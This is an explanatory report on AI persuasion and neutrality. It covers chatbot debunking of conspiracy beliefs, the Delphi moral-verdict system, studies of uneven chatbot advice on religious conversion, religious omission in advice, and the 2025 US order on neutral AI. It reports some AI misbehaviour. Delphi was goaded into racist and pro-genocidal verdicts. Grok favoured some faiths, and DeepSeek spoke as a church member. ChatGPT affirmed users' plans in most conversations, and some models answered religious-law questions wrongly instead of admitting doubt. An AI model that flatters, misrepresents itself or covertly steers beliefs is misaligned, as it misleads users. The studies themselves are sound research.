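Rabb and colleagues also tested what happens when people receive a verdict without reasons. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. One group discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it. Another was told only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, and a third discussed working from home.

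The table compares their results with those of Velez and colleagues. The figure for the bare label is the difference between two results that Rabb and colleagues report. The two experiments covered very different subjects, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

| Method | Subject | Effect in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare label | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | About 0.2 |
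| Reasoned dialogue | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 0.64 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Universal basic income | 0.36 |
| Eight weeks of hidden argument | Universal basic income | 0.03 |

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, got a similar result with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply telling them they were wrong. Warning labels on social media posts can work better, but they usually concern a headline people have just seen rather than a belief they already held.

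Reasoned dialogue is the most effective method and also the easiest to defend, because it gives people evidence they can check. People shown only a label have to trust whoever wrote it, and people steered covertly don't know there is a verdict to dispute.

However, like the experiments on warning labels, these experiments measured belief, not legitimacy. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they might well object if their everyday assistant argued with them uninvited.

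Prior beliefs can also bias how people treat a correction. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in reactions to an automated fact-checker, though it was weaker when people learned that the fact-checker was 97% accurate. Publishing a system's error rate might therefore reduce this bias, as long as the rate is low.

### Religious and identity-defining beliefs

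The antisemitism experiment is probably the closest of these to religious belief, because hostile stories about Jews have been part of some people's religious, ethnic and political identities for centuries. Belief still fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, about as much as for ordinary conspiracy theories. The debunking group's average belief was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 about a month later. The conversation worked less well on participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

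Party loyalty didn't stop people from changing their views either. In the election experiments, the strongest believers in fraud changed theirs the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to change. Tailoring the argument to their values worked no better than tailoring it to their factual claims.

But these are all beliefs about events, even when people hold them for reasons of identity. None of the experiments asked a Christian to defend the resurrection or a Muslim to defend the divine origin of the Quran. *Just the Facts* found that religious participants changed their minds about conspiracy theories roughly as much as others did, but their response to evidence about the moon landing doesn't show how they would respond to evidence about God.

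The results might not carry over for several reasons, the most important being that the chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts. A chatbot can tell someone who thinks the Earth is 6,000 years old about the dating of rocks, and the experiments suggest this would have some effect. It has no comparable facts about whether the soul survives death. It could still use philosophical arguments, such as the problem of evil, but these experiments didn't test such arguments on religious believers.

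Religious people have also often heard the main objections, along with their own tradition's replies. A theologian who has spent years on the problem of evil, for example, is unlikely to learn much from an eight-minute chat. Previous exposure to counterarguments didn't weaken chatbots' effect on belief in conspiracy theories, but people who had found those arguments unconvincing changed their beliefs less.

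People who give up a religion can lose their congregation, marriage or job, but few people risk such losses by accepting that Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy. In *Just the Facts*, even among people whose friends and family mostly shared their conspiracy theory, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control group. However, having friends who agree is much less binding than belonging to a church.

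Chatbots might also be quite good at weakening religious beliefs, since they can already weaken political ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations about subjects like immigration and housing reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, while attempts to increase it failed.

If a chatbot lowered people's belief that the moon landing was faked, independent evidence would show that their beliefs had become more accurate. There is no such check for the real presence of Christ in the Eucharist, so a ten-point drop in Catholics' belief in it would show only that the chatbot was persuasive.

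## Delphi and AI moral verdicts

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released Delphi, an online system that gave verdicts on right and wrong. Visitors could type in any situation and get a few words back. "Helping a friend" returned "It's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" returned "It's bad". The verdicts came without reasons or any indication of whose view they were. Delphi's developers said that it only predicted what people would think, so it is a good test of whether a moral verdict can be neutral if it reports majority opinion.

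### How opinions became verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training Delphi on 1.7 million examples, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.45 million of these came from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry. Its makers gathered everyday situations from sources like the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then paid online crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about those situations, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am.

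Jiang and colleagues split each rule into a question, such as "Running the blender at 5am", and a correct answer, such as "It's rude". Each action also had a label of good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual). The researchers multiplied the examples by turning statements into questions, adding background details and writing reversed rules for Delphi to reject. Social Chemistry has only about 292,000 rules, so the figure of 1.7 million overstates how many opinions people gave.

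Delphi's headline accuracy was 92.8%. The researchers showed crowdworkers a sample of its answers to new examples and counted an answer as accurate if at least two of three crowdworkers judged it plausible. This works for uncontroversial questions, but three people are too few to find the majority view on a divisive subject. If 60% of a population thinks something is wrong, a random panel of three will vote the other way about 35% of the time.

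The researchers also compared Delphi's answers directly with the labels.

| Task | Delphi | Always giving the commonest label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between good, discretionary and bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| The same, with good and discretionary merged | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Agreeing or disagreeing with a rule of thumb | 98.0% | 50.0% |

The first score is lower mainly because Delphi confused good actions with discretionary ones. This confusion is often harmless, as in the researchers' example of eating apples.

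The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 79.5%. But Delphi had trained on over a million examples from the same sources as the test, while GPT-4 was given no examples. Some of the gap must come from Delphi's familiarity with how these crowdworkers judge and phrase things.

### Rewording the question

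Delphi often responded sensibly to new details. Killing a bear was "wrong", killing one to save a child was "okay", and killing one to please a child was "wrong". But other changes reversed the verdict when they should have made no difference.

| First wording | Verdict | Second wording | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |
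| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude |
| Becoming a cyborg | Acceptable | Becoming a robot | Bad |

The last pair comes from Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* Delphi failed to treat similar cases alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions, such as creating jobs, can shift the verdict towards approval.

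The researchers also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor, homeless or otherwise defined by economic status. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the figure to 0.2%. The first wording is ambiguous, and Delphi may have reasonably treated it as a description of how the world is.

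### Four million questions

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and examples spread on social media. The Allen Institute for AI added a disclaimer within days, and shortly afterwards required visitors to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything.

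One version of the disclaimer read: "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." The developers also withdrew a feature that compared two actions, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public. A version trained on these corrections rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%. But it still answered in the same form, so a visitor who typed "Should I yell at my coworker?" would get what looked like advice, despite the disclaimer.

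### Describing and prescribing

A month after Delphi's launch, Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that its developers had confused describing morality with prescribing it. They developed the argument in a peer-reviewed paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). A survey that finds that most people disapprove of something describes those people's views, whereas a system that answers "It's wrong" about a new situation tells the user how to behave, whatever its developers intended.

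Talat and colleagues also point out that Delphi's data mixed several kinds of judgment. Delphi answered "You shouldn't" to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" and "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. A church's rule forbids the first, and the second is a health matter, but Delphi used the same tone for both as it did for genocide. Attribution would have easily fixed the coffee answer. "The Mormon church tells its members not to drink coffee" is accurate, and a Mormon and an atheist can both accept it.

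Their other main objection is that nobody can argue with such a system. The crowdworkers don't know what verdicts it has produced from their work, and the developers say the verdicts aren't their own. Talat and colleagues consider the right to contest a judgment essential because moral views improve through disagreement, and they call a moral system built from existing opinions "populism without democracy".

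In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views by country since 1981 without endorsing them. They wrote that treating majority opinion as binding would require further arguments, which they didn't make, and that they opposed using Delphi for real decisions. The more cautious 2025 version describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants and says that most of the crowdworkers were white and educated. It states that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" and leaves open whether a better system should ever give people ethical advice.

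Delphi's answers lacked the country, date and percentage that a survey result would give, so the comparison with a survey is unconvincing, and the critics are right about the system the public used. But they go too far in arguing that any model that generates moral judgments must prescribe. Models like Delphi assign a probability to each possible answer. After checking those probabilities against real votes, the developers could have described people's moral views by displaying something like "About 60% of our crowdworkers would call this wrong".

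### Blind tests against a newspaper ethicist

Newer assistants write paragraphs of moral reasoning, which people rate highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults compared GPT-4's moral evaluations with those of university students without knowing which were which, and rated GPT-4's higher. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the higher ratings to writing style.

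*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated answers to 50 dilemmas and found the AI's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

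In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reduced differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, and used only dilemmas published after the model's release. In a blind pilot study, participants chose the AI's advice 57% of the time. The eleven academics and clergy who made this choice picked it 55.5% of the time, not significantly different from an even split.

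The main study divided 642 people into three groups.

| What participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
| --- | --- |
| The dilemma alone | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The large rise between the first two groups is hard to interpret because they answered different questions. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, and the others said which answer was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question, so the seven-point gap between them is a fair measure of how much people mark advice down when they know it comes from an AI.

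These dilemmas covered matters like infidelity and moving someone's unattended beach gear. Readers may want help with those, but few would see a wrong answer as an attack on their religion or politics.

### Distrust of utilitarian advice

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrust utilitarian advisers, who recommend whatever produces the most well-being overall, even if that means harming one person to save several. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human advisers.

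PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes another experiment. In serious cases, participants credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice. The two results are compatible, though they seem to point in opposite directions, because someone can think a chatbot capable of moral judgment and still not want its advice.

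*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions also depended partly on whether the verdict matched what they already believed, and questioned whether AI could mediate moral disputes effectively. This dependence on prior belief makes it harder for AI verdicts to gain legitimacy.

### Whether the advice changes anyone's mind

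Jiang and colleagues argued that reporting moral opinions need not influence anyone. Most of the experiments on influence test an AI that argues for a view, which is a stronger intervention than reporting one.

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, researchers asked it in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that these answers affected what people decided. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), after an AI argued against their judgment, about 32% of participants reversed it in a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, and about 37% did in the version about pushing a man off a footbridge.

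*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes last. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that was utilitarian. They had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone, discuss them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judge them alone again two weeks after that.

Each chatbot strengthened participants' inclination toward the kind of reasoning it used. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination just after the discussions, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. Some of this may be due to memory, because participants saw the same dilemmas each time. Still, even if people generally distrust utilitarian advisers, these participants were influenced by one.

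The most recent model in these studies had the least effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others received no advice. Participants rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

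ChatGPT may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with people, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots had principles to defend, whereas ChatGPT had been told only to discuss the donation. An assistant's moral influence probably depends a good deal on whether its developer gives it a position to argue for.

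### Majority opinion as a neutral verdict

The best argument for reporting majority opinion is that the alternatives look worse. An earlier system, MedEthEx, learned from a single medical ethicist and, according to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, couldn't learn from two who disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that starting from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the verdict neutral.

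Talat and colleagues note that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma, so a system trained there could approve of discriminating against this minority. They contrast moral questions with a famous contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was very close. Jiang and colleagues reply that if there are moral truths, averaging people's judgments might approach them too. But averaging worked for the ox because high guesses cancelled out low ones. A shared prejudice pushes most people in the same direction, so the average preserves it.

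Norms also change. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A Delphi trained on Americans' moral judgments from 1958 would have told an interracial couple that their marriage was wrong. Calling that answer neutral implies that the couple had no grounds for complaint, which is a moral position.

Someone also has to choose which population's moral views the AI should reflect. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many Indians consider it unclean. The choice of population would also determine the verdict on abortion, which few people in France but most people in Nigeria consider morally wrong. A Catholic might object that the church has never settled moral questions by majority opinion.

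Delphi's developers didn't fully trust the majority either. They counted it as an error whenever Delphi rejected a human right, whatever the crowdworkers thought. In 2025 they also tested a hybrid that combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on hostile queries but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Overruling the crowd on genocide is surely right, but it means the developers are deciding the answer by their own values.

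Attribution solves part of this problem. "In a 2021 Gallup poll, 94% of Americans approved" is a factual claim that a reader can check, and it shows that 6% didn't. The assistant should take the figure from a real survey, because models are poor at estimating one. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older models were clearly off from the average ratings of 940 people in 52 of 60 situations. Even an accurate figure can pressure people, since they are more likely to call an action wrong if they think most others avoid it.

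People also can't learn from a percentage why abortion would be wrong or permissible. They need reasons for that, although reasons from only one side can steer them, as Lyu and colleagues' chatbots did. An opponent of abortion who is told "It's okay" can only reject it. But if the assistant says that some philosophers think a fetus has no interests until it can feel, she can answer that a sleeping adult can't feel anything either.

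## Chatbots on religious conversion and religious advice

An AI assistant can favour one religion over another without stating that either is true. If it congratulates a Buddhist who wants to become Catholic but warns a Catholic who wants to become Buddhist, both will notice that it favours Catholicism. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models for such uneven treatment.

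### Asking about both directions

The researchers chose 14 religious identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shia, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint (Mormon), Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. Someone can move from any of these to any of the other 13, which makes 182 ordered pairs. For each pair, a simulated user told the model that they had belonged to the first group all their life and were "feeling drawn toward becoming" a member of the second, and asked for its thoughts. The models received no other information about the user. They gave 3,640 answers in total.

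Another model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. To check these scores, six people rated 28 of the answers. GPT-5.4's agreement with their consensus was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, and 88% of its scores were within a point of theirs. This agreement is good, but the sample was small and the raters seem to have come from the research group. GPT-5.4's instructions also described the task as evaluating answers "for bias", and Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that this framing may have influenced both the raters and GPT-5.4.

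They then calculated two averages for each religion: J, the mean score when people wanted to join it, and L, the mean score when people wanted to leave it. Two measures describe each model:

- **Supportiveness** is the average of J + L − 8 across all the religions. It is positive if the model tends to encourage changes of religion and negative if it tends to discourage them.
- **Asymmetry** is the average of |J − L|, the gap between J and L regardless of its direction. It is zero if the model supports joining and leaving each religion equally.

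Here is an example with three religions and invented scores.

| | To A | To B | To C | Support for leaving (L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From A | – | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| From B | 6 | – | 4 | 5 |
| From C | 5 | 5 | – | 5 |
| Support for joining (J) | 5.5 | 4 | 3 | |

J − L is +3 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, so asymmetry is (3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2. Supportiveness is (0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. This model is slightly encouraging overall but strongly favours A.

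The three differences always add up to zero, because every answer about joining one religion is also about leaving another. Disfavouring one religion therefore makes the others look better. Suppose a model strongly discouraged people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses (1), moderately encouraged Witnesses to leave (6) and was neutral about everything else. Each of the other 13 religions would then score about +0.4, although the model's answers favoured none of them.

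Random variation also pushes asymmetry above zero, even for a perfectly fair model, so the fact that all 20 models were asymmetric is weak evidence of bias. The size and consistency of the gaps are better evidence.

### Results by religion and by model

All 20 models supported joining Catholicism more than leaving it, and supported leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage someone to join the Witnesses were 67% lower, and the odds that it would encourage a member to leave were 58% higher. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism.

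The models differed on most of the others. Buddhism averaged close to even, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it.

Anthropic's Claude models tended to discourage conversion, and the other models tended to encourage it. According to a BYU press release, Anthropic's and Meta's models showed the least bias. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven by a wide margin. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that the decision deserved "clarity, not spiritual tourism", which scored 2. It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that a lasting attraction "may be what Christians call grace", which scored 7. It advised both users not to rush.

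Models also gave different answers to identical questions. When an agnostic was considering the Latter-day Saints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested talking to former members and looking into the archaeology of the Book of Mormon. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 answered as if it were a church member ("we believe in continuing revelation") and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be at work. That answer was misleading whatever one thinks of the religion, because a chatbot isn't a member of any church.

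In a smaller test with three models and four religions, changing the wording shifted the scores somewhat but left the religions in roughly the same positions. The main study covers only opening questions from users with no history, and real conversations are usually longer.

Five of the six researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The sixth is from the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which publishes material on the church's history. They belong to a consortium called CEFE-AI, with researchers at Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). According to a Sinai and Synapses interview with David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, the idea for the consortium came from the Latter-day Saints' church. The researchers therefore have an interest in how AI treats religion, and in one of the 14 identities in particular.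 But they state their affiliations on the first page, which the doctors in Facebook's abortion fact-check failed to do, and they have published their data.

### Why some reports put agnosticism first

Christianity Daily's *Study finds AI models most favor agnosticism*, published in June 2026, appears to contradict these results. It reports that models encouraged people to adopt agnosticism in 70% of cases, ahead of the Bahá'í faith at 63% and Catholicism at 61%. Jehovah's Witnesses ranked last at 3.1%.

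The article describes the same consortium's work, covers the same 14 identities and also places Claude among the least biased models. The figures almost certainly differ because they count different things. The 70% covers encouragement to become agnostic, which corresponds to J. The paper's ranking uses J − L, which subtracts encouragement to stop being agnostic. Israelsen and colleagues found that models supported people both in becoming atheists or agnostics and in giving up those positions.

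Suppose agnosticism scores 5.5 for joining and 6 for leaving, while Catholicism scores 5 and 4. The models then encourage joining agnosticism more than joining Catholicism, but the joining score minus the leaving score is −0.5 for agnosticism and +1 for Catholicism. So the models seem to encourage people to become agnostic, but encourage agnostics to leave even more.

The same confusion came up in the *Sinai and Synapses* interview, when the interviewer said atheism and agnosticism had done "pretty well" and Wingate objected that atheism was second worst. National Catholic Reporter called both "somewhat disfavored", which matches the paper's ranking. That ranking is an average across models, but Grok 4.20 favoured atheism and agnosticism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 disfavoured both.

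### Whether equal encouragement is fair

Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether an assistant should support people who want to change religion. They think it could reasonably question every change or affirm every change, but they object to a model that questions changes involving some religions and affirms those involving others. They decline to call this uneven treatment bias, because religions differ in how much they demand, how they affect families and how open they are to newcomers.

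What converts can expect, and the risks they face, vary by religion and country. Orthodox rabbis traditionally discourage would-be converts, so an assistant that did the same would give an accurate impression of what to expect. Leaving Islam is punishable by death in a few countries. An assistant that affirmed every change of religion equally would score zero on asymmetry but give some users dangerous advice.

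The drawbacks of membership don't fully explain the Jehovah's Witness results. Witnesses refuse blood transfusions and shun many people who leave, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned both when it discouraged people from joining. But shunning is also a reason not to leave, since a former member may lose contact with parents or children. A model that weighed only such drawbacks would urge caution about both joining and leaving, whereas these models discouraged joining and encouraged leaving. Staying may do a particular person more harm than being shunned, but an assistant that assumes this is judging the religion as well as describing it.

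Facts about religions also can't explain why the models disagree with each other, since converting to Buddhism requires the same things whether a person consults Gemini or Grok. This disagreement is the best evidence that at least some of the unevenness is unjustified. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that the differences between models come from the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds.

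Other members of the consortium have been less cautious than the paper. CEFE-AI (2026) calls the pattern "conversion bias" in its slides. Wingate, who isn't one of the paper's authors, told Sinai and Synapses that the unevenness is "not defensible", arguing that anyone could make "a laundry list of grievances" about any religion. That's true, but some grievances are more serious than others, and his criticism fits Grok's answers about Catholicism and Buddhism much better than it fits a warning about blood transfusions.

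A fairer standard would ask the same questions about every religion: what it requires, how it treats people who leave, and which of its historical claims scholars dispute. Claude's comment about the Book of Mormon would meet this standard if Claude also raised the disputed history of the Exodus with someone considering Judaism. Answers about different religions could still differ in how encouraging they were. The 7-point scale can't test this standard because it measures encouragement, not whether the reasons were true or applied evenly.

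### Advice that leaves religion out

People often ask for help with serious personal problems without mentioning religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 150 questions of this kind, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. About three quarters of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and people from faith communities and partner universities supplied the rest.

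An answer scored 1 if it mentioned any religious idea, practice or leader, and 0 if it didn't. The mean was 0.084, or about one answer in twelve. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to mention religion. The figures below come from Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), except those on existential questions, which come from Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026).

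| Subject | People who expected religion | AI answers that mentioned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions than for practical ones. That conclusion is doubtful, because these figures and part of the paper's own results section suggest the opposite.

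The study's design also exaggerates the gap. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where models and people differed most, so the mean of 0.084 doesn't apply to moral questions in general. Their survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between "two ordinary people". Someone might expect a neighbour to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so. The average response was about 3 on a 5-point scale, where 3 meant "Maybe".

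The scoring may also have been too strict. In one of the paper's main examples of an answer without religion, GPT-5.4 suggests the user could talk to a "spiritual advisor".

Even so, models rarely mentioned religion on questions where it would help many people. Leaving it out has the advantage of treating all religions alike. Mentioning religion more often might worsen the unevenness in the conversion study. According to Deseret News, Grok 4.20 was one of the two best models at mentioning religion but the worst on conversion.

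An assistant that leaves religion out of its advice isn't neutral between religious and secular help, even if nobody intended a slight. For example, it might tell a grieving widow to consider a therapist, a friend or a support group. If she belongs to a church, her pastor may be at least as useful, and the assistant can mention clergy without taking a view on whether God exists.

Relevance matters more than a fixed quota, though. Wingate and colleagues also criticise a model that said the universe is 13.8 billion years old without mentioning creation stories. Evidence settles that question, so adding young-earth creationism would create false balance. Users can still ask how Genesis fits with the Big Bang.

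In one example from the CEFE-AI slides, a user who is having an affair with a co-worker asks, "Do I need to stop?" The summary of the model's answer covers company policy, office gossip and the distress an affair can cause, but not whether the affair is wrong. A mention of Christianity would have raised the score, but an atheist who believes in keeping promises could also reasonably complain about this answer.

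Wingate suggests ending the answer with an offer to explore religious perspectives. This seems a good solution for many personal questions, because it helps believers and an atheist can ignore it in a second. It also lets the user say which religion, if any, they have in mind.

Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models for *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, a French-language benchmark, and call pluralism an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology and ethics. A Christian who asks whether Jesus rose from the dead may find a list of different religions' answers evasive. But an assistant that simply said yes would be giving Muslims and atheists a Christian verdict. Graham and Noble also found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the question included words like "according to Christianity". With that wording, the user gets a clearly attributed Christian answer that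 the assistant doesn't have to endorse.

### Questions of Islamic law

A question that names a religion may still be ambiguous. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, quotes Raza Merchant, who built a chatbot for Shia Muslims because general-purpose AI "often lacked the religious context" to answer their questions accurately. Sunni Muslims follow four main schools of law, which sometimes give opposite rulings. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools approve of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools don't.

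Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested whether models knew such rulings and whether they declined to answer when unsure. They took 120 questions from an authoritative encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked each in Arabic and English for all four schools, making 960 questions. GPT-4o, the best model in English, got 46% of the English questions fully right. It did best on the Hanafi school (56%) and worst on the Maliki school (37%), perhaps because more Hanafi material is available online. In Arabic, it got only 28% fully right, although the encyclopedia was in Arabic.

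The researchers then warned three models that mistakes would have terrible consequences and told them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. They used 48 questions in each language.

| Model and language | Declined to answer | Answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 90% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, English | 0% | 45% |

A stronger warning made GPT-4o more cautious in English but made Fanar, a smaller model designed for Arabic and English, less cautious. Fanar declined to answer 25% of the English questions after the first warning but only 4% after the stronger one, when it got 54% wrong. In Arabic, it declined 84% after the stronger warning. The sample was small, and the models are now old, so newer ones may do much better. But none of these models could be relied on in both languages to decline questions it would otherwise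 get wrong.

Declining to say what the Maliki school teaches about a funeral prayer is different from declining to say whether abortion is wrong, because the first is a question about a text, and a Muslim and an atheist can check the answer in the same encyclopedia. Neutrality therefore gives a model no reason to withhold a ruling it knows. If it doesn't know the ruling, it should say so. Islamic jurists have long admired such admissions, and Atif and colleagues quote a saying that whoever says "I don't know" has "amassed half of knowledge".

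Gemini's caution in Arabic prevented nearly all its errors but left most questions unanswered. A more useful reply would identify the schools for which the model has high confidence and suggest asking a scholar about the others. A scholar can also ask about the person's circumstances, which often affect the advice.

### Religious thinkers and AI companies

AI companies have been talking to religious leaders for several years. Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, though its broad principles don't cover how to answer someone who wants to change religion. Deseret News reports that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah, an atheist, has more recently engaged with faith leaders including Pope Leo XIV. Johnnie Moore, who leads a Christian organisation, says he has urged AI developers to value religion as "wisdom compounding through the centuries", whether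 or not they are religious.

These conversations can bring problems to developers' attention. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5 to 15% for other religious groups. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that companies greatly reduced this bias and similar bias against Jews after public criticism. He suspects that nobody did the same for the Jehovah's Witnesses, and that models learned from the many hostile comments about them online. If he is right, how biased a model is against a religion depends partly on whether anyone has complained about that bias.

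So it matters whom the companies consult. The consortium's four universities are Baptist, Catholic, Jewish and Latter-day Saint. Its slides list ways that AI might approach religion, including protecting religious freedom and representing religion fairly to nonreligious people. Another item on the list, "Amplify the good in religion", would be a strange instruction for an assistant that is supposed to be neutral between believers and their critics, and an atheist in the group would probably have objected to it.

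Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models. Wingate wants companies to write down how their models should handle religion, even if he disagrees with the rules they choose. Written rules would help people who never get a private meeting with the companies. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, could read the rule, ask a chatbot about joining and leaving several religions, and complain if the answers broke it.

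## The US demand for neutral AI and the tests of political bias

AI companies have published more rules about politics than about religion. The US government added its own in July 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Companies and researchers test models for political neutrality in several ways, and the same model can pass one test and fail another.

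### How the order defines neutrality

The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers models that agencies buy, not the chatbots that companies offer the public. It sets out two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
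- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The order targets intentional slant, so it doesn't cover a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training data. Even a deliberate slant seems to be acceptable if the vendor is open about it, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The order therefore relies partly on disclosure, which is sensible because an agency can read a document more easily than it can establish a developer's intentions.

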